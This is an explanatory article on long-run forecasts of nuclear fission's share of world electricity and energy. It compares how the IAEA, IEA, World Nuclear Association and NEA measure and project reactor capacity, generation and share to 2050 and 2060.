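# Long-run forecasts of nuclear fission's share of world energy and electricity

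## What the forecasts measure, and where fission stands now

Nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, supplies a little under a tenth of the world's electricity. Several organisations publish forecasts or scenarios for that share in 2050 or 2060. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, issues a low and a high projection every year. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises a group of mostly rich countries, builds scenarios for the whole energy system. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, adds up what governments hope to build. Critics of the industry expect the share to keep shrinking. The figures differ widely. Much of the difference reflects disagreement about the future, but some comes from counting different things.

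Apart from its reactor, a fission plant is an ordinary steam power station. Neutrons split uranium nuclei in the fuel, releasing heat and more neutrons, which keep the reaction going. The heat makes steam, which drives a turbine connected to a generator. About a third of the heat becomes electricity. The rest escapes through the cooling system, and accounting for it complicates energy statistics.

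### From capacity to share

Capacity is the most power a plant or a fleet can deliver at one moment, in gigawatts (GW). Gross capacity is what the generators put out; net capacity leaves out what the plant itself uses for its pumps and other equipment. Generation is the electricity produced over a period, in terawatt-hours (TWh). The capacity factor is generation divided by what the plant would have produced at full power all year. Fission's share of electricity then follows from four numbers, one of them simply the hours in a year:

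share = capacity × 8,760 hours × capacity factor ÷ total generation

The IAEA's *Energy, Electricity and Nuclear Power Estimates for the Period up to 2050* (2025) reports that fission produced 2,670 TWh in 2024, or 8.7% of the world's 30,529 TWh of electricity. It puts net operating nuclear capacity at the end of that year at 377 GW. At full power for 8,760 hours, that capacity would have produced about 3,303 TWh, so the capacity factor was 81%.

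The IAEA warns against calculating capacity factors from its tables in this way, because its capacity figures are for the last day of the year while its generation figures cover the whole year. A reactor that starts up in December adds its full capacity to the tables but almost no generation. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026) averages only over reactors that reported generation during the year, and gives 82.9% for 2024 and 83.7% for 2025. The rough method is therefore off by a couple of percentage points for the present fleet.

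The capacity factor in a forecast deserves more caution, because it is an assumption and headlines about gigawatts leave it out. In the IAEA's low case, capacity grows by about half between 2024 and 2050 while generation grows by 70%. For that to happen, the capacity factor would have to rise from roughly 81% to roughly 92%. At the 2024 factor, the same reactors would produce about an eighth less electricity in 2050.

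Fission's share depends just as much on total generation, so it can fall even while fission's output grows. In 2025 fission's output rose by 1% and the world's total generation by 2.7%, according to *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060* (Hunt, 2026), a news account of the IAEA's next edition. To keep its share, fission would have needed to generate about 72 TWh more than the year before, which equals the output of some 10 GW of additional capacity after closures. In 2024 new reactors added 6.8 GW and restarts 1.6 GW, while retirements removed 2.9 GW.

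### Electricity, final energy and primary energy

Some forecasts cover all energy, and fission's share of that is much smaller than its share of electricity. Final energy is the fuel and power delivered to homes, factories and vehicles. The IAEA estimates that it totaled 452 exajoules in 2024 (one exajoule is about 278 TWh), of which electricity made up 20.5%. Fission's 8.7% of electricity was therefore about 1.8% of final energy, assuming grid losses reduced all sources of electricity by the same proportion. Fission's share of final energy can rise even if its share of electricity doesn't. The IAEA projects that electricity will reach 43% of final energy by 2050, which would make the same 8.7% of electricity 3.8% of final energy.

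Primary energy, meaning energy as people first take it from nature, is harder to measure. Coal has a measurable heat content, but statisticians need a convention for a reactor or a wind farm. The IEA's *Understanding and using the Energy Balance* (2017) describes the physical content method, which international statistics now follow. This method counts energy at the first point where it has several practical uses. It therefore counts the electricity from wind, sun and falling water, but all the heat from fission, including the two-thirds that never becomes electricity.

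Measurements of reactor heat are hard to obtain, so the Energy Institute's *Methodology 2025* (2025), which explains the figures in a widely used annual review of energy statistics, assumes that reactors convert 33% of their heat to electricity and divides nuclear electricity by 0.33. Reactors generated 2,670 TWh of electricity in 2024, which by this rule took about 8,090 TWh of heat, or 29 exajoules. The IEA's world total for that year is roughly 650 exajoules, so fission's share of primary energy was about 4.5%. Counting only the electricity gives 9.6 exajoules and a share of about 1.5%. Scenario studies for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change have often used this second method, called "direct equivalent".

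Older statistics mostly use another convention, substitution, which credits a non-fossil source with the fuel a fossil plant would have burned to make the same electricity. In an example from Ritchie and Rosado (2026), *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts*, 100 TWh of either solar or nuclear electricity counts as 250 TWh if fossil plants are assumed to be 40% efficient. Under the physical content method, the solar electricity counts as 100 TWh and the nuclear as about 300. Substitution would put fission at around 3.5% of primary energy in 2024, because it counts slightly less energy for nuclear than the physical content method does and much more for hydro, wind and solar. The IEA abandoned its version of substitution because the conversion factors were arbitrary and the method recorded energy losses that had not occurred. The Energy Institute stopped using substitution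 in 2025.

These conventions are all valid, but they favour different sources. Wind produced 8% of the world's electricity in 2024, nearly as much as fission, yet the heat rule makes fission's contribution to primary energy look more than three times as large as wind's. The heat rule also distorts trends. When a solar farm replaces a coal plant of equal output, total primary energy falls because the coal plant's waste heat is no longer counted, so fission's share rises even though no one has built a reactor. The IEA advises analysts to look at shares of electricity and of final consumption as well, because the choice of convention affects neither. Share of electricity is the clearest measure, and most long-run nuclear forecasts either state it or give enough data to calculate it.

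### The share since 1970

In 1970 fission supplied less than 2% of the world's electricity. The plants that utilities ordered in the following years came into service through the 1970s and 1980s, and the share almost doubled between 1980 and 1990. It peaked at 17.5% in 1996, according to the World Nuclear Industry Status Report, an annual survey by analysts sceptical of the industry (cited in Green, 2026, *Nuclear power’s quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight*). By 2025 the share had fallen to about half its peak, the lowest level in nearly half a century.

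According to the World Nuclear Association, fission's output rose more and more slowly until 2006, slipped for five years, and then dropped sharply in 2011 and 2012, after the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. It has since recovered, reaching a record 2,702 TWh in 2025. Green puts that only 40 TWh, or 1.5%, above the 2006 level. Over the same period, the world's total electricity generation grew by about two-thirds. Fission's share has therefore fallen since 2006 mostly because total generation grew while fission's own output barely changed overall.

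According to Green, fission outside China produced 14% less electricity in 2025 than in 2006, and Chinese growth made up the difference, keeping the world total flat. A new reactor also changes the national share less in China than in any other country. In 2024 China was the second-largest producer of nuclear electricity, but its 418 TWh was only about 4% of its supply. France produced 364 TWh, which was 64% of its electricity. The United States, the largest producer, got 17% of its electricity from fission, or 782 TWh. The three countries accounted for almost 59% of the world's nuclear generation, so any world forecast depends heavily on the decisions of a few governments.

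### Why the figures for 2025 disagree

Even for a year that is over, the main sources give different numbers.

| Source | Capacity | Generation in 2025 | Share of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, in Hunt | 377 GW net, end of 2025 | up 1% on 2024 | 8.4% |
| Status Report, in Green | 369 GW, end of 2025 | 2,703 TWh net | 8.8% |
| World Nuclear Association | 400 GW net, end of 2025; 423 GW gross, 2026 | 2,702 TWh | around 9% |

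The International Energy Agency's numbers are higher still. It counted 2,850 TWh of generation for 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear power generation set record in 2025, IEA says* (2026), and 420 GW of capacity for 2024. World Nuclear News' *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (2026) gives nuclear's current share as 9%.

The capacity figures are easier to reconcile. The World Nuclear Association's gross figure is about 6% higher than its net figure, and the IEA's 420 GW fits the gross count. The remaining gap comes from reactors that are licensed but not running. Most are in Japan, where operators shut the fleet down after Fukushima and have restarted only part of it. The IAEA listed 23 reactors, with 19.7 GW of capacity, as suspended at the end of 2024. Adding these to its 377 GW gives 397 GW, close to the 398 GW that the World Nuclear Association calls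 "operable" for the same date.

The Status Report is stricter than the IAEA about which reactors it counts as operating. It counted 404 on 1 January 2026, according to RenewEconomy, while the IAEA counted 413 a day earlier. By the middle of 2026, the Status Report listed 30 reactors as in long-term outage, 18 of them in Japan. Ukraine may explain part of the difference. The IAEA's list for 2024 includes all fifteen Ukrainian reactors as operational, although the six at Zaporizhzhia, which Russian forces occupy, have generated no electricity since 2022. Those six have a capacity of about 5.7 GW, which is most of the difference between the 377 GW and 369 GW totals.

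These choices matter when someone mixes sources. Dividing the World Nuclear Association's 2,702 TWh by what its 400 GW could have produced gives a capacity factor of 77%. This is well under the 83.7% it publishes because the 400 GW includes the idle Japanese reactors, which the published average leaves out. The association's 2050 figure is in gross gigawatts, so comparing it with today's 400 GW net overstates the growth.

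The net counts of fission's output agree to within a few terawatt-hours, so the spread in the share comes more from how sources use net and gross figures. The IAEA gives nuclear generation in net terms but its historical breakdown of electricity by source in gross terms. Its 8.4% share implies a world total of about 32,100 TWh, of which the IEA's 2,850 TWh would be 8.9%. The Status Report's 8.8% probably also rests on gross figures throughout. Its net 2,703 TWh would be 8.8% only of a world total near 30,700 TWh, and adding 2.7% growth to the IAEA's 2024 world total already gives about 31,350 TWh. The share given as "around 9%" is a rounded figure.

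In the IAEA's own series, nuclear's share of electricity fell from 8.7% to 8.4%, but growth of 1% in nuclear output and 2.7% in all electricity would lower it only to 8.6%. The rest of the fall looks like a revision of the world electricity total. Totals for recent years are estimates, and when the IAEA prepared its 2025 edition, the latest full data from the United Nations and the IEA were for 2022. A change of two or three tenths of a point between editions is therefore weak evidence that nuclear's share really changed.

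### Forecasts, projections, scenarios and targets

A forecast is what its maker expects to happen. A projection is what follows from stated assumptions, whether or not anyone believes them. A scenario is a consistent storyline with no probability attached, and a target is what a government says it wants. People use these words loosely, especially in the press. In November 2026, World Nuclear News, the industry's news service, wrote that the IEA had raised its "forecast" for nuclear power, although the same article quotes the IEA's director on the agency's scenarios, "none of which are forecasts".

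The IAEA bases its projections on the judgement of experts, who go through the world's reactors and building projects country by country and assess what is plausible under two sets of assumptions. The low case assumes that present trends continue, with few new laws or policies. The high case takes account of climate policy and of national plans to expand nuclear power. The IAEA describes the results as a plausible range that is "not intended to be predictive", and it does not claim that the range covers every feasible outcome. Both cases use the same path for electricity demand, so the gap between the low and high shares reflects only uncertainty about reactors. A forecaster who was also unsure about demand would need a wider range.

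The IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook* presents scenarios. Current Policies assumes the measures already in force, and Stated Policies adds those that governments have announced. Net Zero starts from the goal of net-zero energy emissions in 2050 and works out a way to reach it, so the IEA will not have made a forecasting error if the world builds fewer reactors than that scenario contains.

The IEA does make forecasts, but over a shorter span. *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026) uses the word for the agency's five-year outlook, in which electricity demand grows by more than 3.5% a year. ExchangeMonitor reports that nuclear generation reaches 3,279 TWh in 2030 in the same outlook, which is growth of about 2.8% a year. At these rates, nuclear's share of electricity would be slightly smaller in 2030 than in 2025. The *World Energy Outlook* published nine months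 later was more favorable for fission and included the prospect of a rising share.

Targets enter the forecasts through the pledge to triple world nuclear capacity between 2020 and 2050, which a group of governments launched at the COP28 climate conference in December 2023 and 38 countries now endorse. The World Nuclear Association projects 1,457 GW of capacity in 2050, assuming that existing reactors run for up to 80 years, every planned and proposed reactor comes into service and every government meets its goal. Although this is formally a projection, in substance it is mostly a sum of targets. It includes 559 GW that belongs to no identified project but is needed to meet the national goals.

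Critics are often the most willing to make forecasts in the strict sense, meaning plain statements about what will happen. Green writes of fission's share that "further decline is certain", but gives no figure or date, so the forecast would be hard to score.

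## The view that world nuclear capacity can triple by 2050

Supporters of a large expansion rarely put a probability on it. They argue that the world needs the reactors, that governments now say they want them, and that the remaining task is to build them. Sama Bilbao y León, director general of the World Nuclear Association, said at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026 that the conversation had moved from whether to triple capacity to how fast the industry could do it (World Nuclear News, *Industry urges nuclear recognition in COP31's 35-by-35 pledge*, 2026).

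### The case for a large expansion

Supporters of tripling nuclear capacity argue that the world needs every low-carbon source to cut emissions. Fossil fuels still generate around 60% of the world's electricity, and demand could double or triple by 2050, according to Jonathan Cobb of the World Nuclear Association (*Energy Day at COP31*, 2026). Low-carbon plants would have to replace most of today's output and cover the growth. The COP31 presidency wants electricity to supply 35% of final energy by 2035, up from about 23%. The IEA estimates that this would take over 15,000 TWh of extra generation a year, nearly half of today's total. Fission's contribution by 2035 would still be small, because the 88 GW of reactors now under construction would generate only about 610 TWh a year, or 4% of the increase.

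Supporters also value reactors as firm power, meaning supply a grid can rely on at any hour and in any season. Bilbao y León says that wind and solar farms add low-carbon electricity, while reactors run around the clock and can supply high-temperature heat to industry. The World Nuclear Association thinks most energy modellers underrate this. Its *Appendix 2*, a review of other organisations' scenarios, objects that levelised cost (the constant price at which a plant just recovers its costs) leaves out the cost of fitting variable sources into a grid. It also objects that modellers assume large cost reductions for solar and wind but almost none for reactors. The first objection is weaker against models that balance a whole grid hour by hour, since these count storage and backup. The second depends on whether reactors will get cheaper.

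Energy security appeals even to governments that care less about emissions. Türkiye imports about three-quarters of its energy and expects the four reactors at Akkuyu to meet around 10% of its electricity needs. China cited both climate change and energy security when it endorsed the tripling goal in March 2026.

The newest argument for this view is that more money is becoming available. The World Bank and other development banks are now open to financing nuclear projects. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Google, Amazon and Meta have backed the tripling goal, along with more than 140 nuclear companies. Technology companies are also signing long contracts for nuclear power. World Nuclear Association's *United States of America* (2026) lists agreements by Meta for up to 6.6 GW by 2035 and by Google for up to 500 MW from new reactors. In June 2026 the US government conditionally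 offered up to $17.5 billion in loans for parts with long lead times for as many as ten large reactors.

Much of the corporate money pays for plants that already exist. About a third of Meta's 6.6 GW will come from two operating stations in Ohio, and Amazon's largest contract, for up to 1.9 GW, is with an operating station in Pennsylvania. Contracts like these can keep old reactors open, but they add little capacity. The World Nuclear Association's *COP31* acknowledges that developers of new reactors need capital to establish a record of delivery, but investors want to see that record before they provide the capital.

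### The tripling pledge

The COP28 declaration commits its participants to work towards tripling nuclear capacity as "a global aspirational goal", in the text published by Natural Resources Canada, *COP28* (2023). As that wording suggests, the declaration has little legal force, and it contains no national quotas, interim milestones or penalties. Participants promise to mobilise investment, support new reactors and review progress each year at the climate conference, and they invite the World Bank's shareholders to encourage nuclear lending. The text gives no figure in gigawatts, but the World Nuclear Association takes the goal to be about 1,200 GW, which implies a 2020 baseline of about 400 GW.

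The US Department of Energy (2023) initially listed 25 countries endorsing the tripling goal, and Togo had brought the number to 39 by November 2026. Signing is a poor guide to which countries will build reactors. Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria have signed but have no power reactors, while India and Russia, which both have large construction plans, are not on the list of signatories in World Nuclear News' *China and Brazil among new signatories to tripling nuclear goal* (2026).

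The declaration's preamble cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) for the claim that capacity roughly triples, on average, in scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C. A few very high scenarios can raise an average, however. In the association's own review of the IPCC's 1.5°C scenarios, capacity in 2050 ranges from 121 GW to over 2,000 GW, with a median of 832 GW, and more than triples in only 31% of them. Tripling is therefore compatible with meeting the climate target, but most of the scenarios that meet it include less nuclear capacity.

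### How the World Nuclear Association reaches 1,457 GW

In *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026 Full Document* (2026), published in September, the World Nuclear Association works country by country, starting with existing reactors and ending with the capacity still needed to meet the government's target. The categories are in gross gigawatts.

| Category | GW in 2050 | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
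| Existing reactors, under 60 years old in 2050 | 171 | They run for at least 60 years |
| Existing reactors, 60 to 80 years old in 2050 | 230 | Owners and regulators extend their lives |
| Under construction | 82 | Builders finish all of them |
| Planned | 114 | All enter service, most by 2041 |
| Proposed | 289 | All enter service, more than half after 2040 |
| Potential | 13 | The least certain projects go ahead too |
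| National targets without projects | 559 | Governments find sites, money and builders |
| Total (after rounding) | 1,457 | |

The association leaves out reactors that governments intend to close, such as Spain's, and those with a known technical limit, such as Britain's gas-cooled reactors. It is otherwise generous in what it includes. For example, its January list of reactors under construction included five, totaling 6.3 GW, on which work had stopped.

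The association calculates the 559 GW by subtracting the capacity in all the other categories from each country's target and adding up the differences. This makes up 38% of the world total and 53% of the new capacity. Existing reactors and identified projects together come to about 900 GW, a little over twice today's gross capacity.

The total was 1,446 GW in January. By 21 October, the World Nuclear Association's *Global outlook for nuclear capacity goals* (2026) had raised it to 1,467 GW, of which 548 GW had no project.

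### The countries that carry the total

Five countries account for about two-thirds of the capacity. The association's October figures for them, in gross gigawatts, are:

| Country | Existing reactors | Under construction | Planned, proposed and potential | Target without projects | Total in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 97.6 | 0 | 7.5 | 294.9 | 400.0 |
| China | 68.5 | 44.7 | 216.6 | 5.2 | 335.0 |
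| India | 8.5 | 6.6 | 30.3 | 57.3 | 102.7 |
| France | 65.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 88.8 |
| Russia | 29.8 | 5.3 | 21.8 | 10.8 | 67.6 |

The American goal of 400 GW comes from executive orders that President Trump signed in May 2025. The orders also call for ten large reactors to be under construction by 2030, and by October 2026 none had been started. In September 2026 the United States and South Korea agreed on a non-binding framework of up to $120 billion for eight large reactors. These would supply roughly 10 GW, while almost 295 GW of the goal has no project behind it. The World Nuclear Association rates the goal's achievability as "Low". On the timetable in its *Assessment of overall global nuclear capacity* (2026), American capacity would rise from 250 GW in 2045 to 400 GW in 2050. The largest five-year increase for the whole world was just over 100 GW, in the 1980s.

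China, by contrast, has plenty of projects but no formal target for 2050. Its 335 GW figure comes from a 2019 study by a research institute under the National Energy Administration, according to World Nuclear Association's *China* (2026). The government aims for about 110 GW by 2030, which existing reactors and those under construction should roughly deliver. Reaching 335 GW would then require starting construction on around 12 GW of reactors a year until the mid-2040s, compared with 10.2 GW in 2025. The association rates the achievability of this as "High", which is reasonable given the pace of Chinese construction. China also accounts for well over half of the world's proposed capacity, so a change in Chinese policy would remove a large part of the 900 GW that does have projects.

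India wants 100 GW by 2047 and has under 9 GW now. A law passed in December 2025 limits reactor suppliers' liability for accidents and lets private companies into the sector, and the government expects companies other than its main nuclear operator to build 46 GW. World Nuclear Association's *India* (2026) again gives a "Low" rating. S&P Global notes that India aimed in 2010 for about 63 GW by 2031–32, and that later governments cut that target by almost two-thirds.

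France's total depends mainly on keeping old reactors running. More than four-fifths of its present capacity would be over 60 years old in 2050, but the approvals described in World Nuclear Association's *France* (2026) concern operation beyond 40 years. The French row also appears to contain an error, because its categories add up to only 78.9 GW, not the stated 88.8 GW. The stated total fits if France builds fourteen new reactors of 1.65 GW each, of which the government has confirmed six and kept eight as an option. World Nuclear Association's *Russia* derives Russia's figure from a target for nuclear's share of electricity and assumes that no reactors retire.

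The United States and India together account for 64% of the capacity that has no project. If neither country fills its gap and every other country succeeds completely, the October total drops to about 1,115 GW, which is short of tripling.

### The Nuclear Energy Agency's four scenarios

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, published an outlook in July 2026. The NEA's *Meeting the moment* summarises the outlook's four scenarios for 2050. In the Low scenario, capacity falls to 347 GW because closures in OECD countries outweigh new projects. Current Trends reaches 619 GW, mostly through planned and proposed reactors outside the OECD. According to S&P Global, this scenario assumes that owners pursue feasible licence extensions and advanced projects. The Ambitious scenario adds more new reactors, including small modular ones, and reaches 883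 GW. Only the Transformative scenario triples capacity, to about 1,324 GW.

The NEA counts almost 400 GW today, which suggests it is using net capacity. In gross terms, its top scenario would be around 1,400 GW, close to the World Nuclear Association's total. This agreement is weak corroboration because the NEA bases that scenario on the same national goals, including those of the United States and India. The NEA's lower scenarios are more informative. The association's 900 GW of existing reactors and identified projects is near the NEA's Ambitious scenario and far above Current Trends, so reaching even that part of the total would require things to go unusually well.

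The NEA estimates that OECD countries would need to spend an average of $68 billion a year on new reactors in the Ambitious scenario and $143 billion in the Transformative one, with a peak near $200 billion during the 2030s. They have spent about $12 billion a year over the past decade. Public budgets are tight, so much of the money would have to come from private investors, who will want governments to share the risks of construction and of uncertain electricity prices.

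OECD countries have built so few reactors over the past 25 years that they have lost suppliers and experienced workers, so money alone would not be enough to triple capacity. Around 80% of the capacity the NEA counts as under construction is outside the OECD. More than 50 GW of OECD capacity is not yet licensed to run until 2040. Small modular reactors could exceed 150 GW in the Transformative scenario, but the NEA thinks the conditions for mass-producing them are unlikely to be fully in place before the 2040s, as Nuclear News' *NEA* (2026) reports.

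### What a sum of targets can show

The association is right that countries' stated ambitions are large enough to meet the global pledge. Adding up national targets is a useful check, because the pledge could have exceeded what its supporters planned to do at home.

The total doesn't reflect how likely this capacity is to be built, because failed projects don't reduce it unless a government gives up its target. If a developer cancels a proposed American reactor, for example, its capacity moves into the category of targets without projects, and the United States still contributes 400 GW. Governments sometimes change their minds or are voted out. The association's index of countries attributes Britain's goal of up to 24 GW to the previous government, and Hungary's new government has ordered a review of its main reactor project.

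Capacity could also end up above the total, because some countries may exceed their targets or adopt new ones, and a few reactors may run past 80 years, which the association excludes. But nearly all the assumptions behind the total depend on something succeeding, and 25 years is long enough for some of them to fail.

The World Nuclear Association called the targets "predominately aspirational" in the January edition of its *World Nuclear Outlook Report* (2026), and it acknowledges that some planned reactors will not be built and some existing ones may close. It considers the American and Indian goals unlikely to be met, though it expects both countries to add a lot of capacity. It also acknowledges that its total implies connecting about 65 GW a year in the late 2040s, roughly double the historical peak. Capacity under construction is a better measure of progress than that total. It rose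 from 76 GW to 88 GW in about a year, a small increase compared with the roughly 1,000 GW of new reactors included in the total.

### The share of electricity that tripling would bring

Capacity of 1,200 GW would generate about 8,300 TWh a year, and 1,450 GW about 10,100 TWh. These figures assume the 2025 average capacity factor of 83.7% and deduct about 5% for the plants' own use. The association's review of scenarios gives a range of totals for world generation in 2050.

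| Gross nuclear capacity | BloombergNEF, current economics: 53,000 TWh | IAEA: 60,000 TWh | IEA Net Zero: 80,000 TWh | BloombergNEF Net Zero: 87,000 TWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 GW (no unassigned targets) | 12% | 10% | 8% | 7% |
| 1,200 GW (tripling) | 16% | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| 1,450 GW (all targets) | 19% | 17% | 13% | 12% |

If electricity demand grows relatively slowly, meeting every target would return fission's share of world electricity to about its 1996 peak of 17.5%, or slightly above it. However, supporters mostly justify tripling as part of reaching net zero, and a net-zero world would run far more of its transport, heating and industry on electricity. In that world, tripling capacity would give fission a share of about 10%, only one or two percentage points higher than today's. Building every identified project and nothing else would more than double today's capacity, but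 fission's share in the net-zero scenarios would be slightly smaller than it is now.

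## The view that fission will hold or modestly raise its share

Most of the figures quoted about the future of nuclear power come from the IAEA and the IEA. Their projections are mostly well below the World Nuclear Association's 1,457 GW for 2050, because neither agency simply adds up what governments hope to build. Both also project that world electricity generation will roughly double by then. Their recent projections imply that fission will supply about 7% to 13% of the world's electricity in 2050, compared with a little under 9% today.

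### How the IAEA builds its two cases

The IAEA estimates electricity demand and nuclear capacity separately. It projects demand using its Model for Analysis of Energy Demand (MAED), which estimates how much energy people will need for uses such as heating buildings and moving freight, based on assumptions about population, economic growth and technology. The IAEA also accounts for national and regional policies, including some still emerging. In the resulting projection, the world approaches but doesn't reach net-zero emissions by 2050. Final energy consumption falls by about 3% between 2024 and 2050, while electricity consumption doubles.

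The capacity figures come from a yearly meeting of outside experts, who use the agency's database of the world's reactors and projections that governments submit for a report on uranium supply. They consider construction projects, licence renewals, closures and upgrades.

In the low case, which the IAEA intends to be conservative, the experts do not assume that a country will meet its nuclear target. In the high case, they give more weight to national plans, as long as the outcome is technically feasible. The agency lists what the high case would need, including investment, demonstration projects for new designs, stronger grids and payments to reactor operators for reliability. Because both cases assume the same future electricity demand, other sources supply less electricity in the high case.

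### The 2026 edition

The IAEA's September 2026 edition is the first to run to 2060. Hunt gives its projected capacities for 2050 and 2060, and the World Nuclear Association's *IEA Scenarios and the Outlook for Nuclear Power* gives those for 2040, all in net gigawatts.

| Case | End of 2025 | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 377 | 535 | 641 | 696 |
| High | 377 | 692 | 1,045 | 1,284 |

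The agency has raised its projections six years in a row. It attributes the latest increase to concern about energy security and the cost of energy, and to renewed interest from lenders such as the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank.

In the high case, capacity grows by an average of 21 GW a year until 2040 and by 35 GW a year during the 2040s, so more than half of the increase to 2050 comes in that decade. In the low case, growth slows to 0.8% a year after 2050. Fission's share would then shrink in any year when world electricity generation grew faster than that, unless reactors ran for more hours.

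Press coverage concentrated on the high case rather than the low case, in which capacity in 2060 is 1.8 times today's. Liu and Meng (2026), in *报告：全球核电装机容量到2060年可能增长两倍*, a dispatch for China's Xinhua news agency, put the possible tripling in the headline and the low case further down. In October the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN General Assembly that nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, according to ABC News' *Nuclear power could more than triple by 2060, UN agency says* (2026). Grossi also said that reactors produced 10% of the world's electricity in 2025, although the agency's own figure is 8.4%.

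Small modular reactors (SMRs), which the IAEA defines as reactors of up to 300 megawatts, make up 28% of the 1,017 GW of new capacity in the high case (about 284 GW) and 23% of the 521 GW in the low case (about 120 GW). Hunt calculates that even the low figure would take 400 reactors of 300 megawatts, or 480 if they averaged 250 megawatts. In Northern America, SMRs could provide about 60% of the new capacity.

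These numbers are hard to reconcile with a low case that assumes present trends continue, because only the first few small reactors are now running or under construction. The previous edition's low case included only about 16 GW of small reactors, though that was for 2050 rather than 2060. If small reactors turn out to be too expensive, and developers don't build large ones in their place, the low case's capacity in 2060 would be about a sixth lower.

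Fission's future share also depends on how long existing reactors keep running. In the high case, about 70% of today's capacity is still running in 2060, while in the low case owners have closed almost two-thirds of today's reactors by then.

### How capacity can grow by half while the share falls

The 2025 edition shows how the IAEA's gigawatts translate into a share of electricity.

| Year | World generation (TWh) | Low case: GW | TWh | Share | High case: GW | TWh | Share |
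|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 30,529 | 377 | 2,670 | 8.7% | 377 | 2,670 | 8.7% |
| 2030 | 36,602 | 425 | 3,095 | 8.5% | 445 | 3,241 | 8.9% |
| 2040 | 46,302 | 519 | 4,051 | 8.7% | 710 | 5,469 | 11.8% |
| 2050 | 62,944 | 561 | 4,534 | 7.2% | 992 | 7,867 | 12.5% |

In the IAEA's low case, nuclear capacity grows by 49% between 2024 and 2050. Nuclear generation grows by 70%, because the IAEA assumes reactors will run for more of the year. But total electricity generation grows by 106%, so fission's share falls to 0.82 times its 2024 level (1.70 ÷ 2.06), or 7.2%. In the high case, nuclear generation grows by a factor of 2.95, so fission's share rises to 1.43 times its 2024 level (2.95 ÷ 2.06), or 12.5%.

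In the low case, fission's share stays steady until 2040 and then falls, as nuclear generation rises by 12% in the 2040s and total generation by 36%. In the high case, growth in the share slows in the same decade. Nuclear capacity rises by 282 GW, far more than the present capacity of China and France combined, but the share rises by less than one percentage point.

Fission would need about 680 GW of capacity to keep its 8.7% share in 2050 at the low case's output per gigawatt, or nearly 780 GW at the 2024 output per gigawatt.

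Fission's share of final energy fares better than its share of electricity, because electricity's own share of final energy more than doubles. Fission rises from about 1.8% of final energy to 3.1% in the low case, even though its share of electricity falls, and to 5.4% in the high case.

The 2026 edition gives higher capacities for 2050, with 641 GW in the low case and 1,045 GW in the high case. If electricity demand and output per gigawatt match the 2025 edition's projections, fission would supply about 8% of electricity in the low case and 13% in the high case. The low case therefore now comes close to holding fission's share, provided that the IAEA has not also raised its demand forecast.

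### Which regions gain and lose capacity

The 2025 edition also divides its capacity figures by region, in net gigawatts.

| Region | 2024 | 2050, low case | 2050, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central and Eastern Asia | 94.5 | 242 | 328 |
| Northern America | 109.6 | 98 | 236 |
| Northern, Western and Southern Europe | 95.4 | 68 | 136 |
| Eastern Europe | 53.6 | 68 | 103 |
| Southern Asia | 11.1 | 45 | 85 |
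| Western Asia | 5.8 | 15 | 35 |
| Africa | 1.9 | 12 | 30 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5.1 | 8 | 20 |
| South-eastern Asia | 0 | 4 | 18 |
| Oceania | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the low case, Central and Eastern Asia, which includes China, Japan and South Korea, gains about 147 GW of nuclear capacity, and its share of the world total rises from a quarter to 43%. Northern America and the richer part of Europe together lose 39 GW.

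The experts are most uncertain about Northern America (the United States and Canada), which accounts for 138 GW of the 431 GW worldwide difference between the low and high cases, compared with 86 GW for Central and Eastern Asia. Fission supplied 16.7% of Northern America's electricity in 2024. Its projected share in 2050 is 8.0% in the low case and 19.3% in the high case.

The high case also falls well short of the biggest national ambitions. It projects 236 GW for Northern America, while the American goal alone is 400 GW, and 85 GW for all of Southern Asia, while India alone aims for 100 GW by 2047. Its 328 GW for all of Central and Eastern Asia is slightly less than the World Nuclear Association expects from China alone. The experts, who judged plausibility project by project, evidently discounted these goals heavily, even though the high case takes national intentions into account.

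### How the IEA's model chooses power plants

The IEA's scenarios come from a model of the whole energy system, in which reactors compete with other sources of electricity. According to the IEA's *About the Global Energy and Climate Model*, the model covers 29 regions. It first uses economic growth, population and past data to estimate demand for things that take energy to make or run, such as steel and household appliances. A power module then meets the resulting electricity demand with existing and new plants. The model feeds the resulting prices back into the demand side and repeats the calculation.

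Parts of the model use logit and Weibull functions to set market shares according to cost. Cheaper technologies get larger shares, but a slightly more expensive one still gets some of the market, whereas a strict least-cost model can drop it entirely. The IEA also allows for political preferences, public acceptance, shortages of capital and how fast an industry can expand. It acknowledges that the result may not be the cheapest path, but considers a broad mix of technologies useful insurance in case one of them disappoints. This approach favours fission where it costs somewhat more than its rivals, but the limits on expansion restrain it where it is competitive.

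The IEA compares power plants by their value-adjusted cost. This starts from the levelised cost and corrects it for how useful the plant's electricity is to the grid:

value-adjusted cost = levelised cost + (average value of electricity on the system − value of this plant's electricity)

The value has three parts. Energy value is the price the plant's output earns, capacity value reflects its contribution to meeting peak demand, and flexibility value reflects how readily it can change its output. Suppose electricity sells for an average of $60 per megawatt-hour, but a solar farm earns only $30 because it generates when other solar farms do. If its levelised cost is $40, adding the $30 shortfall gives a value-adjusted cost of $70, before any correction for capacity or flexibility. A reactor that runs day and night earns about the average price, so a levelised cost of $90 stays near $90, and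 the cost gap between the two plants shrinks from $50 to about $20.

Value-adjusted levelised cost of electricity (VALCOE) largely answers the World Nuclear Association's complaint that levelised cost ignores the cost of integrating variable sources into a grid. But it also helps other rivals of fission. Lavery, in *VALCOE cost comparison method may favour hydrocarbon-fired power generation*, points out that fossil-fuelled plants can earn more by selling when demand peaks. Operators can choose when to run a gas plant, while a reactor needs to run most of the time to recover its construction cost.

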